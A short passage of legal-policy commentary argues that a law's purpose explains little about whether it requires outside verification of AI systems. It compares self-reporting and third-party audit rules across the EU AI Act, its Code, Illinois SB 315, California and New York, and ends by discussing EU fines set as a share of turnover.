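A law's purpose explains little about whether it requires outside verification. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the EU with California and New York as relying mostly on developers' own reports, and treats Illinois as the exception. That description fits the text of the AI Act but fits the Code less well, since the Code normally requires outside evaluators. New York removed its audit requirement within months of Illinois adopting one, although both legislatures were trying to prevent the same kind of harm. The AI Act's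 combination of purposes doesn't explain the size of its fines either, since the EU also sets fines as a share of turnover in its data protection and online platform laws.
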